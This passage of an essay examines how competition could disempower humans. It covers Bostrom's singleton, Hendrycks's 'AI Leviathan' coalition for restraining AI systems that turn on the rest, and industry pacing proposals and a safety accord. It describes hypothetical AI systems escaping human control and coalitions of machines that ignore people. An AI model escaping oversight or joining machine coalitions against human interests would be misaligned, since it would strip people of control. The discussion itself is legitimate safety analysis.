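Obedience does not protect people here, because nobody gives an order that the machines ought to refuse. The chief executive in Hendrycks's story handed over one task at a time, and each decision was sensible. If millions of people do the same, people as a whole can end up with little influence even if every assistant carries out its instructions perfectly.

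On the other side, most pensioners produce nothing for sale, yet in rich democracies they live fairly well and politicians court them. They have savings and votes, and the law protects both. Everybody else might live like this if they owned shares in the machines. But younger people have reason to keep this arrangement going, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government run mostly by machines would have no such reason. People with superintelligent advisers might foresee the danger, though, and secure their position while institutions still needed them.

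Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody knows how fast it would work. It is easiest to stop early, but a country that tries to stop it then has to worry about falling behind the others.

### What could stop selection?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked what people could do if competition led to a terrible outcome. He imagined very efficient minds gradually displacing those that spend time on jokes, music and love, until the world was full of wealth but possibly had nobody conscious left to enjoy it. He argued that nobody has good grounds to be confident this won't happen, though he did not predict that it will.

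Bostrom points out that people could lose such a competition in two ways. Their competitors might take everything they have, or people might keep what they have while their share of the economy shrinks. The second could be comfortable. If people's share fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich. But Bostrom doubts that they could protect their property forever from much stronger competitors, who might rob them openly or get governments to pass unfair laws.

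One remedy would be to prevent ruthless competitors from arising, but Bostrom thinks this would not be enough by itself. Error-checking can stop copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine with one another. Some people alive today would also happily become ruthless competitors if they could.

The alternative is to change which traits succeed. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban, because the efficient minds would keep doing the jobs where they are most useful. If ruthless systems increased their wealth by 8% a year and considerate ones by 5%, an annual tax of about 2.8% on the ruthless systems' wealth would cancel their advantage.

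A single country would struggle to keep this up. If its rules held growth to 5% while a neighbour without them grew at 8%, the neighbour would be about four times as large after 50 years. Selection among countries would have replaced selection among the machines inside the country. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax before its economy fell behind its neighbour's.

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level, could keep selection under control. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a superintelligent machine that is both benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful. Even a self-enforcing moral code might qualify. A singleton wouldn't need to interfere much in ordinary life, as long as it could step in when something threatened it.

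On this view, one superintelligence without a desire for power could protect people, but only if it, or whoever directed it, were stronger than every possible rival. Such a system would be very different from the obliging assistant that LeCun describes. Having no strong rivals is also dangerous, because rivals help bring down bad governments by taking in exiles, putting pressure on tyrants, and showing people that life could be better. If a world government had a 1% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance that it would become one within a century would be 63%. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make global, permanent oppression more likely, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards one now.

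His claim that only a singleton would be enough is less drastic than it sounds, because his definition includes an alliance that enforces a few basic rules. The claim also assumes that restraint is a disadvantage, which it might not be if customers can verify it.

Hendrycks suggests designing better motives for AI agents and limiting what they can do, and he also wants institutions that support cooperation. One of them is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that restrains any system that turns on the rest. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people need a power above them all to keep the peace. In a coalition of 100 equally strong systems, a defector would face 99 opponents, and no member could rule the others without persuading many of them to join in. The coalition is therefore less likely to become a tyranny than a single supreme machine.

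Policing takes resources, however, and each member would be better off if the others did it. The coalition would therefore have to punish members that shirked as well as those that attacked. It would also need a reason to protect people. Hendrycks's doubts about group selection apply here, because a coalition of machines could keep order among its members and do nothing for us. Its founders would have to make most of the members care about people from the start, though that is still easier than making every machine do so.

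### Slowing the race

Regulation can also make unsafe systems unprofitable, as it has made carelessness expensive for airlines and nuclear power stations. It is particularly difficult for AI companies because they compete over leads of a few months and every safety check takes time. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the competing companies.

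Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would go further than the accord. Each measure would relieve a different competitive pressure.

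| Measure | Pressure it would reduce |
|---|---|
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones | To set each new model to work on its successor immediately |
| Outside evaluators with the same access as employees | To cut corners where nobody can see |
| The accord's controls and audits | To skip expensive checks because rivals might be skipping them |
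| Coordination with China on safety | To keep racing because the other country might |

Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In evolutionary terms, the practice spreads because it attracts staff. This can work only for practices that recruits know and care about.

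The waiting period is the most direct attempt to slow selection, because it lengthens the time between generations. Its effect depends on how short the cycle already is. If a company takes 180 days to produce each new model, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI had cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would reduce the number of generations from about 12 a year to three. The rule would therefore have the greatest effect when progress was fastest, which is when people would otherwise have the least time to check what they had built.

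Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the gap between this and Amodei's own recommendation to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. The gap is a small example of Bostrom's point that competitors may give up restraint before anyone has overtaken them. But Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading the day it announced these measures. A single day's price is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down.

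In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. If machines escaped human control after six more generations, he calculates, a 14-day wait for each would delay the disaster by 84 days. By the same reasoning, 90-day waits would delay it by 540 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei replies that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes that powerful AI can be safe. The argument from selection gives him some support, since a company that stops leaves its competitors to continue without it. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will stop.

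Other critics object to who is making the proposals. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning. A rule that slows everyone equally could help the leader stay ahead. This is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that slower development would be less safe. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

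LeCun rejects slowing down. According to 박, he said in Seoul that AI development is safer than building jet aircraft if it has proper safety standards. But airlines cannot fly a new jet until a regulator has certified it, even if the manufacturer is far behind schedule, so his comparison supports compulsory rules more than it supports letting companies set their own pace.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still help companies that would gladly pay for audits if their rivals did too. It would do much less to restrain a company that saw a chance to win the race by breaking its promise.

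An American law could bind every company in the United States, but it would not end the competition between countries. Amodei therefore wants the government to seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions lengthen American companies' lead, which makes it easier for them to wait. The restrictions also give China a reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help the two governments warn each other of an accident but would not slow AI development in either country.
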